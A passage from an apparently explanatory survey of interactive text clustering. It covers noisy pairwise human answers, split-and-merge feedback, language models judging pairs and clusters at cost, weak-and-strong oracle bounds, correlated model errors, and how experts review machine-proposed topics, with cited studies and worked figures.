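If the fragments are impure, correct answers can make the grouping worse. Suppose a fragment contains 12 questions about missing cash and three about exchange rates. Its representative is one of the 12, and the reviewer correctly matches it to a group of 40. The three exchange-rate questions move too and are now wrongly grouped with 52 questions instead of 12, so the number of false pairs rises from 36 to 156. If the representative is one of the three instead, the 12 cash questions end up in the wrong group. These mistakes go unnoticed because the reviewer never compares items within a fragment.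 The reviewer could check for them by comparing each representative with three other random members of its fragment, which takes 600 answers for 200 fragments. When the representative is one of the 12, this check would find an exchange-rate question 55% of the time.

### When some answers are wrong

*Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) defines p as the probability that an answer is wrong. It is below one half and, in the version the paper's algorithms are designed for, the same for all pairs. Even a small p makes the simple procedure inaccurate, because an item is compared with 38 representatives of other groups on average before it reaches its own, and any of those comparisons can produce a false match. With 77 known groups in random order and p = 0.01, only 69% of the items would end up in the right group, fewer than the 72% of bank questions that k-means placed correctly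 without any answers. With p = 0.05, only 24% would. These figures are pessimistic, because people make most of their errors on a few similar groups and seldom confuse, for example, a stolen card with an exchange rate.

The procedure is more reliable if it compares an item with several members of a group and takes the majority answer. With p = 0.2 and five independent comparisons, the majority is right about a given group 94% of the time. But each item has 76 wrong groups, so a 6% error rate produces more than four false matches per item on average. To place every item correctly, the procedure therefore needs more comparisons per group, and that number grows with the size of the collection.

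Mazumdar and Saha prove that any method needs at least on the order of nk/(1 − 2p)² answers when p is close to one half. They also describe a method that needs at most on the order of nk log n/(1 − 2p)². That limit quadruples when p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and again when p rises to 0.4. A version that runs quickly needs at most on the order of nk² log n/(1 − 2p)⁴ answers, and its limit grows 16-fold with each of those increases in p.

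The guarantees also require groups of a minimum size. If a text belongs with one of two other texts and is unrelated to the rest of the collection, only answers about these three texts can help place it. The method will misplace it with probability at least p, however many other questions the reviewer answers.

In this model, repeating a question always returns the same answer. The assumption comes from experience with paid online workers, who may all look up the same unreliable web page. Mazumdar and Saha cite experiments in which asking more people removed only about 20% of the errors. In their later tests, on answers from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, majority voting sometimes increased the errors. As with the rare cancer cells, a vote cannot help when most readers misunderstand an ambiguous text. Comparing the item with a different member of the group gives new evidence,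 unless the item itself is ambiguous.

Transitivity also spreads errors. One false must-link between two groups of 40 creates 1,600 false pairs. *Interactive Clustering* (2023), a software package by Erwan Schild, tracks what the answers imply and reports contradictions, for example when A belongs with B and B with C, but somebody has separated A from C. Such a conflict can appear only if the reviewer answers a question that earlier answers have already settled. The smallest set of 5,929 answers contains no such question, so any error in it would remain hidden. A project whose reviewers make mistakes should therefore collect some redundant answers.

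### Splits and merges

Split and merge requests apply to whole clusters. In a model that Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum introduced in 2008, an algorithm proposes a grouping, the user names one cluster to split or two to merge, and the algorithm proposes another grouping, which may look completely different. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) allows for users who make mistakes, as long as they are right more than half of the time. Its algorithm gives every possible grouping a weight, reduces the weights of those that conflict with the user's response, and chooses the next proposal so that any response will conflict with groupings that hold a good part of the remaining weight.

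If each of the k groups comes from a list of M possible sets, the number of rounds is on the order of k log M. If the bank questions lay along a line and every group were an unbroken stretch of it, M would be about 4.7 million and k log₂ M about 1,700. If any set of texts could be a group, M would be 2ⁿ, and k log₂ M would equal nk again. The method therefore saves work only if the algorithm starts with a limited list of plausible groups. The user may also have to read an unfamiliar grouping in every round.

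*Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, 2013) starts from an existing grouping and keeps most of it. The user may ask to split a cluster that contains items from two or more target groups, or to merge two clusters that contain items from the same group. The user does not say which items go where, since that would mean reading every item in the clusters. The algorithm is *local*, so it may reassign only items in the clusters the user named.

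The algorithm decides where those items go using a tree of the whole collection, which it builds by repeatedly joining the two sets with the highest average similarity. For a split, it follows the cluster's items down from the top of the tree and cuts the cluster where they first separate. For a merge, it finds the deepest branch that holds at least a minimum share, η, of each cluster's items. It moves those items into a new cluster and leaves the others where they were, so merging two impure clusters can produce three clusters.

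The initial errors limit the number of requests. The splitting error, δₒ, is the number of target groups in each proposed cluster minus one, summed over all proposed clusters. The merging error, δᵤ, is the number of proposed clusters each target group is spread over minus one, summed over all target groups. For the proposal {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f}, δₒ is 1 because {c,d} mixes two groups, and δᵤ is 2 because each of the two target groups is spread over two clusters. One split and two merges repair this proposal.

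For the 200 pure fragments and 77 groups, δₒ is 0 and δᵤ is 123, so 123 correct merge requests are enough. The simple procedure needed up to 15,400 answers for the same job. Much of the difference is work that the user now does without being prompted, because to request a merge they must first find two fragments that belong together among 19,900 possible pairs.

Impure merges make the guarantee much looser. If η is above 0.5, the algorithm needs at most δₒ splits and

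2(δᵤ + k) log n / log(1/(1 − η))

merges. With η = 0.6, that is about 3,500 merges for the fragments. If two clusters may share as little as one item, the known guarantee requires the merge requests to come at random, and their number can grow with the square of δᵤ. All of these results assume that any part of a target group is, on average, more similar to the rest of its group than to any part of another group. The tree then completes each group before adding outsiders.

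Awasthi and colleagues tested the split method on business listings at Google, where users report faults such as one firm's name appearing with another's address. Operators then examine the cluster behind the listing and request a split or a merge. The test applied a simpler version of the method, which uses only the items in the cluster, to 20 clusters that mixed several businesses. It split 19 of them cleanly, meaning that no business ended up on both sides. Splitting around the two best centres produced 13 clean splits, and a spectral method that favours halves of similar size produced three. The test did not measure the operators' time.

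Awasthi and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on five sets of about 300 posts from 20 online forums. They started from the correct grouping and moved each post to a random other group with probability 0.5. A program that knew the correct grouping then made valid requests at random, up to a limit of 20,000. With a high η, the algorithm usually recovered the correct grouping after a moderate number of requests. With a lower η, it quickly got close but often could not finish, because the tree did not match the forums well and the algorithm kept splitting off unusual posts and merging them back. Performance improved when they removed the two or four most unusual posts from each forum, but reviewers of a real collection cannot discard unusual texts.

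In another test, each post kept its correct group with probability 0.95. On the sets without unusual posts, the method often needed fewer than 100 requests. These sets had about 200 posts each, so only about ten posts were in the wrong group, and someone who had found them could have moved them by hand in about ten steps. Correcting a single misplaced post through requests takes at least a split and a merge. Splits and merges are therefore a poor way to fix scattered errors, though they work well when the machine has divided one topic into several clusters or combined two topics.

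### Interactive clustering for a chatbot

Awasthi and colleagues consider same-or-different answers unrealistic in many settings because they take users much more effort than splits and merges. Schild and colleagues, who develop chatbots for banking, argue that comparing two sentences puts less strain on memory than choosing from a long list of labels. People need to know what is in a cluster to split it, but they can compare two texts without that overview. Neither group timed people in these experiments.

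Schild and colleagues used 500 French questions about bank cards, which experts had already sorted into ten intents of 50 questions each, such as reporting a lost card or raising a payment limit. Two questions belong together if they need the same response. In each round, the software selected 50 pairs, a program used the experts' labels to mark each pair as same or different without error, and a constrained clustering algorithm regrouped all the questions. The algorithm was given the correct number of groups. The researchers tried 192 combinations of text preparation, vectors, pair selection and algorithm, and ran each five times.

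They measured the results with the *v-measure*, which is the same as NMI in its usual form. The first grouping, made without any answers, scored 19% on average. Across all runs, it took an average of 2,950 answers to reach 80% and 3,800 to reach 100%. The method of choosing pairs made a large difference. The table shows the average number of answers for each method, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Pairs in each round | To reach 80% | To reach 100% | To decide every pair |
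|---|---|---|---|
| Closest questions in different clusters | 1,460 | 2,510 | 4,920 |
| Random questions in the same cluster | 2,250 | 2,820 | 2,860 |
| Random questions | 3,050 | 3,600 | 3,640 |
| Farthest questions in the same cluster | 5,090 | 6,330 | 6,380 |

Similar questions in different clusters often belong together, and a must-link then joins everything already linked to either of them. Two random questions belong together only about 10% of the time. In the fastest run to 80%, 269 of the 550 answers were must-links. Comparing the farthest questions in a mixed cluster probably produces mostly cannot-links, which provide less information. The closest-pair method does poorly in the last column, perhaps because it never checks pairs within a cluster and so cannot directly confirm that a cluster is good.

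With the best settings for each goal, reaching 80% took about 650 answers on average, and deciding every pair took 1,630. The next table compares these results with the theory for 500 items and ten groups.

| Measure | Answers |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 124,750 |
| Upper limit of the simple procedure, nk | 5,000 |
| Average of all runs, every pair decided | 4,430 |
| Worst-case minimum, (n − k)(k − 1) | 4,410 |
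| Simple procedure in random order, on average | about 2,700 |
| Best settings, every pair decided | 1,630 |
| Best settings, 80% v-measure | 650 |
| Smallest set that decides every pair | 535 |

The best settings needed far fewer answers than the worst-case minimum because the machine could use the wording of the questions and nobody chose the answers to prolong the work. But the average run needed more answers than the simple procedure does with no machine grouping, so a badly chosen algorithm or selection method can waste more effort than the machine saves. The measured counts are optimistic for a real project, where the number of groups is unknown, their sizes differ and people make mistakes.

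Labelling the 500 questions directly would take 500 decisions. Using same-or-different answers to reach a grouping that scores only 80% saves time if each answer takes less than 77% as long as choosing a label. Using them to decide every pair saves time if each answer takes less than 31% as long. Direct labelling also requires a list of intents, and experts often revise that list while they work, which can mean relabelling earlier questions. Same-or-different answers need no list, so they are most attractive before anyone has agreed on the topics.

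Waiting for the computer also adds to the time required. Hierarchical algorithms were slow in the first rounds and became faster as answers accumulated, while COP k-means started fast and became slower and more erratic. Schild's doctoral thesis, *The significance of valuing human expertise in annotation* (2024), includes a study of human and computing costs and concludes that the method is realistic in an industrial setting.

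Schild and colleagues left the handling of conflicting answers to later work, and the thesis offers help in finding and resolving disagreements between annotators. In the simulation, the fastest run to 100% used 950 answers, 641 of them must-links. Joining 500 questions into ten groups takes only 490 must-links, so at least 151 repeated what other answers already implied, probably because the software chose 50 pairs at a time. These repeated answers could expose an annotator's mistakes, though they are wasted if the annotator makes none.

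Each additional round improves the grouping less as the grouping gets better. With the closest-pair method, raising the v-measure by one percentage point took about 24 answers between the initial 19% and 80%, and about 53 answers between 80% and 100%. The thesis proposes indicators of whether another round is worth the expert's time, and the data collection *cognitivefactory/interactive-clustering-comparative-study* (Schild, 2021) includes a study on predicting this. A project can't calculate the v-measure because it has no reference, but it can count how many of the last 50 answers contradicted the current grouping. If only one did, and an answer takes ten seconds, that correction took more than eight minutes. This count covers only the kind of pairs the software selects. If those are the closest pairs in different clusters, the count would reveal topics that still need merging but not clusters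 that still need splitting.

The accuracy of a classifier trained on the clusters is a poor guide to when to stop correcting them. In Schild and colleagues' test, accuracy was 98% before any human answers, fell as the grouping became more useful, and settled at around 94% once the v-measure reached 75%. The machine's own clusters follow the wording of the questions, so a classifier can learn them easily even if the questions in a cluster need different responses.

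The results may not hold when there are many more groups. With the best settings, deciding every pair took about three times the minimum number of answers. At the same ratio, the 3,080 bank questions would need about 18,000 answers, or 50 hours at ten seconds each. Labeling each question directly with one of 77 topics would take about 13 hours at 15 seconds each, so a team that already has a good list of topics would do better to use that method.

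## Using a language model to make a few human corrections go further

A person would need about 50 hours to group the 3,080 bank questions by judging whether pairs of them are the same or different. In June 2023, GPT-3.5 made 20,000 such judgments about the same collection for $10.25. The person could then just explain the task and give a few examples. Whether the model's judgments improve the grouping depends on how often it is wrong and which texts it gets wrong.

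### Three places for a model

In *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering*, Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a written instruction and up to four worked examples, and used it at three points in the clustering process.

- *Before clustering.* The model writes key phrases for each text that describe what matters, such as the customer's intent. The system embeds the phrases, appends their vector to the text's own, and runs k-means as usual.
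- *During clustering.* The model answers same-or-different questions about 20,000 pairs. A version of k-means then adds a penalty for each answer that the grouping violates.
- *After clustering.* The system picks the 500 items whose nearest and second-nearest clusters are almost equally close. The model decides whether each item belongs with typical members of its current cluster. If it doesn't, the model considers the next four clusters in order of distance, and the item moves to the first one that fits. If none fits, it stays.

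The table compares the results with those of plain k-means. The first three rows show the percentage of texts placed in the right group. The last two collections contain names to be grouped by what they refer to, so "Joe Biden" and "President Biden" belong together. Their scores are averages of three kinds of F1.

| Collection | Groups | K-means | Key phrases | Pair answers | Reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
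| Bank questions | 77 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 59.6 | 64.1 |
| Assistant queries (CLINC) | 150 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 77.8 |
| Tweets | 89 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 59.0 |
| Names (OPIEC59k) | 490 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Names (ReVerb45k) | 6,700 | 82.7 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Key phrases helped on every collection. Pair answers helped most on the tweets but made the grouping of the bank questions worse. The method also needed more human input than four examples, because Viswanathan and colleagues used labelled validation data to set the penalty for violated answers.

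The written instruction helped more than the examples on one dataset and less on another. On the OPIEC59k names, key phrases scored 80.0 with both, 79.8 without the examples and 79.1 without the instruction. On the assistant queries, dropping the examples removed most of the gain in NMI, while dropping the instruction removed none of it.

Reassignment added little because the model was least reliable on the items it had to check. On the assistant queries, 95% of its pair answers were right overall, but it moved 149 of the 500 doubtful queries and only about 85 of those moves (57%) were right. On the tweets, 90% of its 78 moves were right, but k-means had misplaced about 1,050 tweets.

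Viswanathan and colleagues also compared the model with a simulated person who always gives the right answer. On the OPIEC59k names, correct answers did not help until there were at least 2,500 of them. A person judging three pairs a minute at $11 an hour would take 14 hours to give that many, at a cost of about $150. The model's 20,000 answers cost $42, which would pay for fewer than 700 human answers. The model did better in this comparison because it gave so many more answers, although only 87% of them were right on this collection.

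These results are from a 2023 model. The best of the three methods put 65% of the bank questions in the right group, compared with 84% for Löwe and Silcock's agents in 2026.

### Letting the model judge whole clusters

Later systems ask the model about clusters, so that one judgement covers dozens of texts. *TopicMerge* (2026) starts from many small, pure clusters. Given other clusters as context, a model chooses which pairs to merge and writes a broader label for each merged cluster. Islam's method drops clusters that fail the coherence check, which makes the remaining ones look better but leaves the posts in the dropped clusters without a topic.

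In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), software proposed 43 merges of clusters whose centres were very close, and a language model approved 31. One approved merge combined complaints about delayed refunds with complaints about refunds that never arrived. The model also split a broad billing cluster into three. The merges raised the average silhouette, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, from 0.63 to 0.70. Silhouette does not measure whether support staff would have wanted the merges. A team that handles late and missing refunds differently would have to undo the refund merge.

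In *Dial-In LLM*, Hong, Ng and colleagues (2024) built a fuller version for Chinese customer service calls. The abstract reports over 100,000 calls, but the appendix reports 11,879, which yielded 55,085 different sentences. In each round, the system clusters the unsorted sentences several times, with a different number of clusters each time. A model reads 20 sentences from each cluster and marks it good or bad. The system keeps the good clusters from the run with the highest ratio of good to bad, then clusters the remaining sentences again. At the end, another model names each cluster by action and object, such as "inquire-promotion", and the system merges clusters whose names are close in meaning.

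NMI rose from 0.79 with k-means to 0.82, and to 0.88 when the system also merged clusters and separated customers' sentences from agents'. On the bank questions, the method's NMI was 0.82, no better than with Viswanathan and colleagues' key phrases, but it needed about 560 model calls instead of 3,080.

Training the models still took a lot of human work. Annotators marked 1,772 clusters as good or bad and named 2,500 clusters of 20 sentences each. The naming meant reading up to 50,000 sentences, for a collection of 55,085. That effort could be worthwhile if the trained models sort new calls for years, but it is hard to justify for a single collection, especially since GPT-4o, without any training, matched the human good-or-bad labels 94% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the best trained model.

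Five experts also agreed more when they marked 100 clusters as good or bad than when they rated them on a scale from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.82 for the good-or-bad marks and 0.59 for the ratings. However, a good-or-bad mark does not show whether a cluster is useful. Hong and colleagues give the example of a coherent cluster named "express-feeling" that is too broad to act on.

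The 1,507 reference groups also came from expert review of machine-proposed clusters. K-means first produced 2,000 clusters. Fifteen experts, each with more than five years in call centres, accepted 1,283 of them and redistributed the sentences in the other 717. Ten more experts then checked the result. Most of the reference groups therefore began as machine clusters that an expert approved, so the reference may favour methods that group sentences by similar wording.

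The experts accepted only 64% of those k-means clusters, whereas a model rated 95% of the clusters in the k-means baseline as good. The two sets of clusters were different, but the gap is hard to explain if the model agrees with experts 97.5% of the time. A project that relies on a model to rate clusters should have people check a sample of its ratings.

### Treating the model's answers as preferences

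Obeying every answer from a language model is risky because a single false must-link can join two whole topics. *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints* (Nie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the clustering algorithm override the model's answers. The system first picks texts well inside each k-means cluster as anchors, and the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compares each anchor with up to 12 nearby texts. Clear matches become must-links, while uncertain or negative answers add no constraint. For cannot-links, the system builds sets of distant texts that the model classifies as all different, using a procedure from *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints*.

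The algorithm then looks for the grouping that minimises

J = S + λ₁ Σ φ(must-link groups) + λ₂ Σ φ(cannot-link sets)

where S is the usual k-means sum of squared distances to the centres. A must-link group contains all texts connected by must-links. If it has m members and the largest number in any one cluster is h, its penalty φ is (m − h)/(m − 1). The penalty for a cannot-link set is the share of its pairs that end up together. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a single wrong group can change J by at most λ₁ or λ₂, however many texts it contains.

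Suppose the model has linked seven questions about delayed refunds with three requests for a refund. Separating the questions from the requests adds a penalty of 3/9 of λ₁, and the algorithm will still separate them if the vectors favour this strongly enough. If each implied pair carried its own penalty, the same separation would incur 21 penalties. A hard rule that linked messages must stay together would forbid the correct grouping.

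About 89% of the must-links and 98% of the cannot-links agreed with the reference labels. Over nine collections, average accuracy rose from 53.1% with plain k-means to 58.8% with the new method. On the bank questions, plain k-means put 63.8% in the right group and the new method 69.3%. COP k-means, which follows the same answers strictly, put only 56.3% in the right group.

In a further experiment, the system chose 2,560 pairs per collection while the clustering was running. The best average accuracy was 58.9% with DeepSeek's answers and 59.8% with perfect answers taken from the reference labels. Paying people to correct all of DeepSeek's answers would therefore raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

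Soft penalties are one reason, since they treat even a certain answer as only a preference. Nie and colleagues also gave the method correct answers about whether randomly chosen pairs of bank questions belonged together, using 385 questions, five from each of 77 topics. It needed answers for 80% of all pairs, about 59,000, to recover the topics perfectly. Comparing each question with one representative per topic takes at most 385 × 77, or about 30,000, answers. Random pairs are also a poor choice here because only 1% of them belong together.

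When Nie and colleagues used the reference labels to remove the wrong must-links, larger penalties worked best. A project that mixes human and model answers should therefore give the human ones more weight.

DeepSeek was less accurate on the 2,560 pairs, which the system chose around texts that had just moved or lay between clusters. Only 42% to 58% of its must-links were right. Counting must-links and cannot-links together, about 70% to 73% of its answers were right, compared with 96% in the main experiment. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the collections include emotion labels on which people disagree. But GPT-3.5 showed the same weakness on doubtful items in 2023, so the weakness persists in a newer model. Such items are good candidates for human review.

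Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of texts. DeepSeek got 8 of 32 test pairs right when the prompt listed the texts in a separate table and referred to them by number, and all 32 when both texts were written out in each pair.

The order of the questions determines how far one wrong answer spreads. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, studied systems that accept each answer and skip every question it settles. Take a topic of 40 texts. If the system first compares one text with the other 39, a wrong "different" separates one text from the rest and makes 39 pairs wrong. If the texts are linked in a chain, a wrong "different" in the middle splits them into two groups of 20 and makes 20 × 20 = 400 pairs wrong. Starting with one fixed text is the best order when errors are rare and independent, and asking about the most similar pairs first can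 be worse than a random order. The closest-pair selection that was fastest in Schild and colleagues' simulation resembles this similarity-first order, so it may be a poor choice when a model gives the answers.

### Cheap unreliable answers and a few reliable ones

The *weak and strong oracle model* describes how to combine many answers that are easy to get with a few that are harder to get. An oracle is any source of answers that an algorithm can consult. Bateni, Dharangutte and colleagues (2023) defined the model for distances between items in *Metric Clustering and MST with Strong and Weak Distance Oracles*. The weak oracle gives the distance between two items and is right with probability 1 − δ, where δ is below one half. Otherwise its answer can be any value, even the worst possible one. Errors on different pairs are independent, but, as in Mazumdar and Saha's model, repeating a question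 never changes the answer. Consulting the strong oracle about an item takes more effort, but once it has examined two items, their exact distance is known.

Bateni and colleagues had a large and a small embedding model in mind, but their theory also fits a person and a language model. If the distance between two texts is tiny when they share a topic and 1 when they don't, a person who assigns a text to its topic is the strong oracle, and the model's same-or-different answers are the weak oracle.

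To guarantee anything about the result, any method needs at least on the order of k strong queries, where k is the number of groups. Bateni and colleagues' method for *k-center*, which aims to minimise the largest distance between a text and its centre, needs on the order of k log² n log log n for n texts. *k-Center under Weak and Strong Distance Oracles* (Friggstad, Jamshidian and Vakilian, 2026) reduced this to k log n log log n. Ignoring constant factors, the newer bound gives about 1,300 texts for the bank questions and 2,800 for a million texts in 77 topics. The older bound gives about 39,000 for the million texts and more than the whole collection for the bank questions.

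The new method guarantees that the largest distance is at most about six times the best possible. In the topic version, the best possible distance is tiny, so even six times that is small enough that nearly every run puts every text in the right group.

When the method uses topics instead of distances, a person at first assigns every text to a topic. Once a topic has enough assigned members, these become its *witnesses*, and the model compares each new text with all of them. If most of the comparisons return "same", the text joins the topic. If it doesn't qualify for any topic, the person assigns it.

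Suppose 20% of the model's answers are wrong and each topic has 25 witnesses. The majority is then wrong about a topic 0.04% of the time. A text is compared with 38 wrong topics on average before the right one, so about 1.4% of texts end up in the wrong topic. The person assigns about 25 × 77 = 1,925 texts. That is 63% of the bank questions, so the method is hardly worth using there, but it is only 0.2% of a million texts. Sorting a million texts would also take about a billion model answers, so a real system would have to compare each text with only the few nearest topics.

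Larger topics need more checked texts. If two similar topics have 13,000 texts each and three checked texts between them, a model with a 20% error rate gets all three comparisons wrong for 0.8% of the texts. These texts, about 100 in each topic, look exactly like members of the other topic. With six checked texts, about one such text remains in each topic. Friggstad and colleagues extend this argument to show that any method that places texts only by comparing them with checked ones needs at least on the order of k log(n/k) checked texts. Methods that compare unchecked texts with each other can avoid this limit.

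Stronger guarantees need many more strong queries. Braverman, Dharangutte and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Error Fair Clustering in the Weak-Strong Oracle Model*, show how to build a small weighted sample on which any grouping scores almost the same as on the whole collection. One version needs on the order of k log⁴ n strong queries. For a million texts in 77 groups, that is 2.8 million queries, more than one per text, before any constant factor.

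### When the model repeats its mistakes

All these savings depend on the errors being independent. In the earlier example, a bank customer complained about the wrong amount of "cash back", which an agent took for a loyalty reward. A model that misreads the question this way will probably answer "different" for every witness about cash machines. If the model misreads one text in ten and gets every comparison with it wrong, while its other answers are wrong 11% of the time, the average error rate is still 20%, but the majority is wrong on 10% of the texts, whether there are 25 witnesses or 250. A misread text does little harm if every topic rejects it, because it then goes to the person, but nobody notices the error if a wrong topic accepts it.

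Using several models helps less than using the same number of independent judges, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, are more likely to make the same mistakes. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to catch with a second model.

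A model's answer can also depend on how many records are already in the cluster. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models decided whether a record belonged to the same French company as a list of verified records. When the list grew from one record to 16, the models wrongly accepted more records of similarly named companies. The rate of these errors rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points for six open models, 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models also recognised more true members, but mostly they became more likely to accept any record.

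One wrong merge makes others more likely. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 31% of records from a particular wrong company when all four records already on the list were correct, and 55% when one of the four came from that company. The rise with list length did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data where a single record with its full address already identified the company. Topics are probably closer to the French case, since one short question seldom defines a topic.

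Comparing texts one pair at a time, as the witness method does, avoids this effect. For systems that show the model a whole cluster, Han and colleagues' remedy was to use labelled records to set a single threshold for how confident the model must be before a record joins. For five models, this raised the share of true pairs found by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, with no detectable loss of precision and no extra model calls.

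## Reviewing proposed topics and their names

A reviewer can read a list of 20 or 50 topics in minutes, and some faults are obvious. For example, Li and colleagues tested problems from mathematics competitions with TopicGPT, which prompts a language model to write topics and merge similar ones. It proposed the topic "Agriculture", which they attribute to the method's fixed prompt. Anyone familiar with the collection would delete that topic at once.

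A missing topic is harder to notice because nothing on the screen indicates it. The reviewer has to know the collection already or read enough texts to find several that fit no listed topic. If the missing topic covers 2% of the texts, someone who reads 50 random texts has a 36% chance of seeing none on that topic and only an 8% chance of seeing three or more, which may be what it takes to recognise a pattern. Someone who reads only the typical examples under each proposed topic could miss it no matter how many they read.

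In interviews from before the era of language models, people seldom looked beyond the list of topics they were given. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Touch*, asked ten people to review 20 topics from a month of New York Times articles. The topics came from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and represents each topic by its most likely words. Participants saw 20 words and the 20 most closely associated articles for each topic. They made 140 suggestions, including 57 for adding words, 25 for removing words and 15 for removing articles. Only one person wanted to add articles to a topic, and could not say which ones because the screen did not show the whole collection. Nobody proposed a new topic, except by splitting an existing one. The interviewers went through the topics one by one, so what was missing hardly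 came up, but many reviewers work through a list in the same way.

Reviewers can also overlook a topic that is on the list. *Discovery-Oriented Faceting* (Li, 2026) ranked 15 clusters in each of four collections, first by size and then by how much their texts differed from the collection's average. For government reports and for bills, the top fives of the two rankings shared two clusters. For patents and for books they shared none, so a reviewer who checked only the five largest topics would have missed all five of the most distinctive ones. Ranking by distinctiveness can bring up a small topic only if the clustering has already formed it. The test involved no users, and the names might not have helped them much, since some were hard to tell apart. Among the patents, "Innovative Personal Care Products" ranked high by size and "Advanced Personal Hygiene Products" ranked high by distinctiveness.

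### Four experts and a list of 22 topics

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) used hour-long interviews about AI policy in India to compare reviewing a machine's list of topics with writing one from scratch. GPT-4 wrote a list of 22 topics from four of the interviews. Two policy experts received this list and transcripts in which the model had labelled the paragraphs. Two others received only the transcripts. Each expert read two interviews and wrote a list, each pair agreed on a joint list, and then all four agreed on a final one.

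| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Topics on the two individual lists | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics that both experts listed | 8 | 6 |
| Topics on the joint list | 27 | 12 |

The final list had 20 topics. Eight matched a topic on the model's list, five combined two or more of the model's topics, and two were parts of a broader one. The model had missed the other five: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia.

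Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as rare but important. Most were fairly rare, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the first four interviews by the experts' count, so rarity can't fully explain the omissions. The model's instructions may also have contributed. Choi and colleagues told it to make the topics as general as possible and broad enough to hold later subtopics, and the experts found the results too general and sometimes overlapping.

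The five topics the model missed reached the final list because the experts who worked without suggestions considered them important. The experts with suggestions mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom wrote new ones. If all four experts had started from the model's list, the final list might well have lacked all five topics, and the model would have appeared to miss nothing. The 15 matches out of 20 probably also overstate the model's performance, since two of the people who agreed on the final list had already adopted many of the model's topics.

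The sample is tiny, though. One expert in each pair listed 14 topics, so the individual lists differ only because one of the other two experts listed 21 and the other 12. Those two may have had different tastes or read interviews about different things. A shorter list isn't necessarily worse, either, since the group considerably shortened the list of 27 topics from the experts who worked without suggestions. The study's second stage, in which the experts assigned topics to paragraphs, provides better evidence of anchoring because it covers many more decisions.

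Still, a project can guard against missing topics with little work by having one person draft a list of topics before seeing the machine's. The person can read just a sample, since a topic that covers 3% of the collection has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 random texts. If a text in the sample fits none of the machine's topics, the person can search for more like it.

### Approving topics one document at a time

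A reviewer can also build the list of topics while reading. Users of BASS, a tool by Li and colleagues, start with an empty list. The tool shows them document summaries with three suggested labels each, and a classifier learns from the labels they approve or write. The classifier also selects the next document to show, favouring those whose labels it predicts with low confidence, a technique called *active learning*. After the user has labelled about 50 documents, the classifier assigns topics to all the others.

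Li and colleagues compared BASS with the automatic methods LDA, TopicGPT and LLooM. LLooM has a language model summarise the documents, clusters the summaries and then has the model name the clusters. The researchers recruited 120 people online, 15 for each combination of tool and collection. One collection was summaries of bills from the US Congress. The other was about 2,000 summaries of science fiction stories, which the researchers had generated with a language model from 16 themes. The table shows how well the groupings matched the reference topics. The topic counts for BASS are averages over its users.

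| Collection | Tool | Topics | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | LDA | 65 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Bills | TopicGPT | 73 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Bills | LLooM | 44 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Bills | BASS | 46 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Stories | LDA | 65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Stories | TopicGPT | 4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Stories | LLooM | 269 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Stories | BASS | 53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

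On the bills, BASS was clearly ahead on ARI and somewhat ahead on NMI. On the stories, its ARI only equalled LDA's, and its other two scores are hard to reconcile because its purity was low but its NMI was the highest of the four tools. The results on the bills are therefore better evidence that BASS works.

The participants also answered questions about the collection before and after using their tool, such as what policies on land use and wildlife have in common. Li and colleagues scored the answers for consistency (how similar in meaning they were to each other) and quality (how similar they were to a reference answer). Both scores improved with every tool, except that LLooM users' answers did not become more consistent. The tools differed significantly only in the quality of the answers about the stories. Similarity is a crude measure, because people can raise it by copying topic descriptions.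 After using TopicGPT, 13% of participants repeated descriptions word for word, compared with 7% for BASS and 5% for LLooM.

People who compared the answers directly saw clearer differences. For each collection, three annotators read pairs of answers without knowing which tool the writers had used, and chose the better one. On both collections, they most often preferred the answers of BASS users. On the bills, they also preferred the answers of TopicGPT and LLooM users to those of LDA users. TopicGPT did much worse on the stories, where it had produced one general topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics.

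BASS users approved 93% of the suggested topics for the bills and 62% for the stories. The bills were easy for the model. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the topics without seeing any documents, more than 95% of its guesses for the bills matched reference topics, but almost none did for the stories. The approval rates therefore probably partly reflect the quality of the suggestions. Anchoring could also have raised them, but we can't tell by how much because no group labelled the documents without suggestions.

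### What the person added

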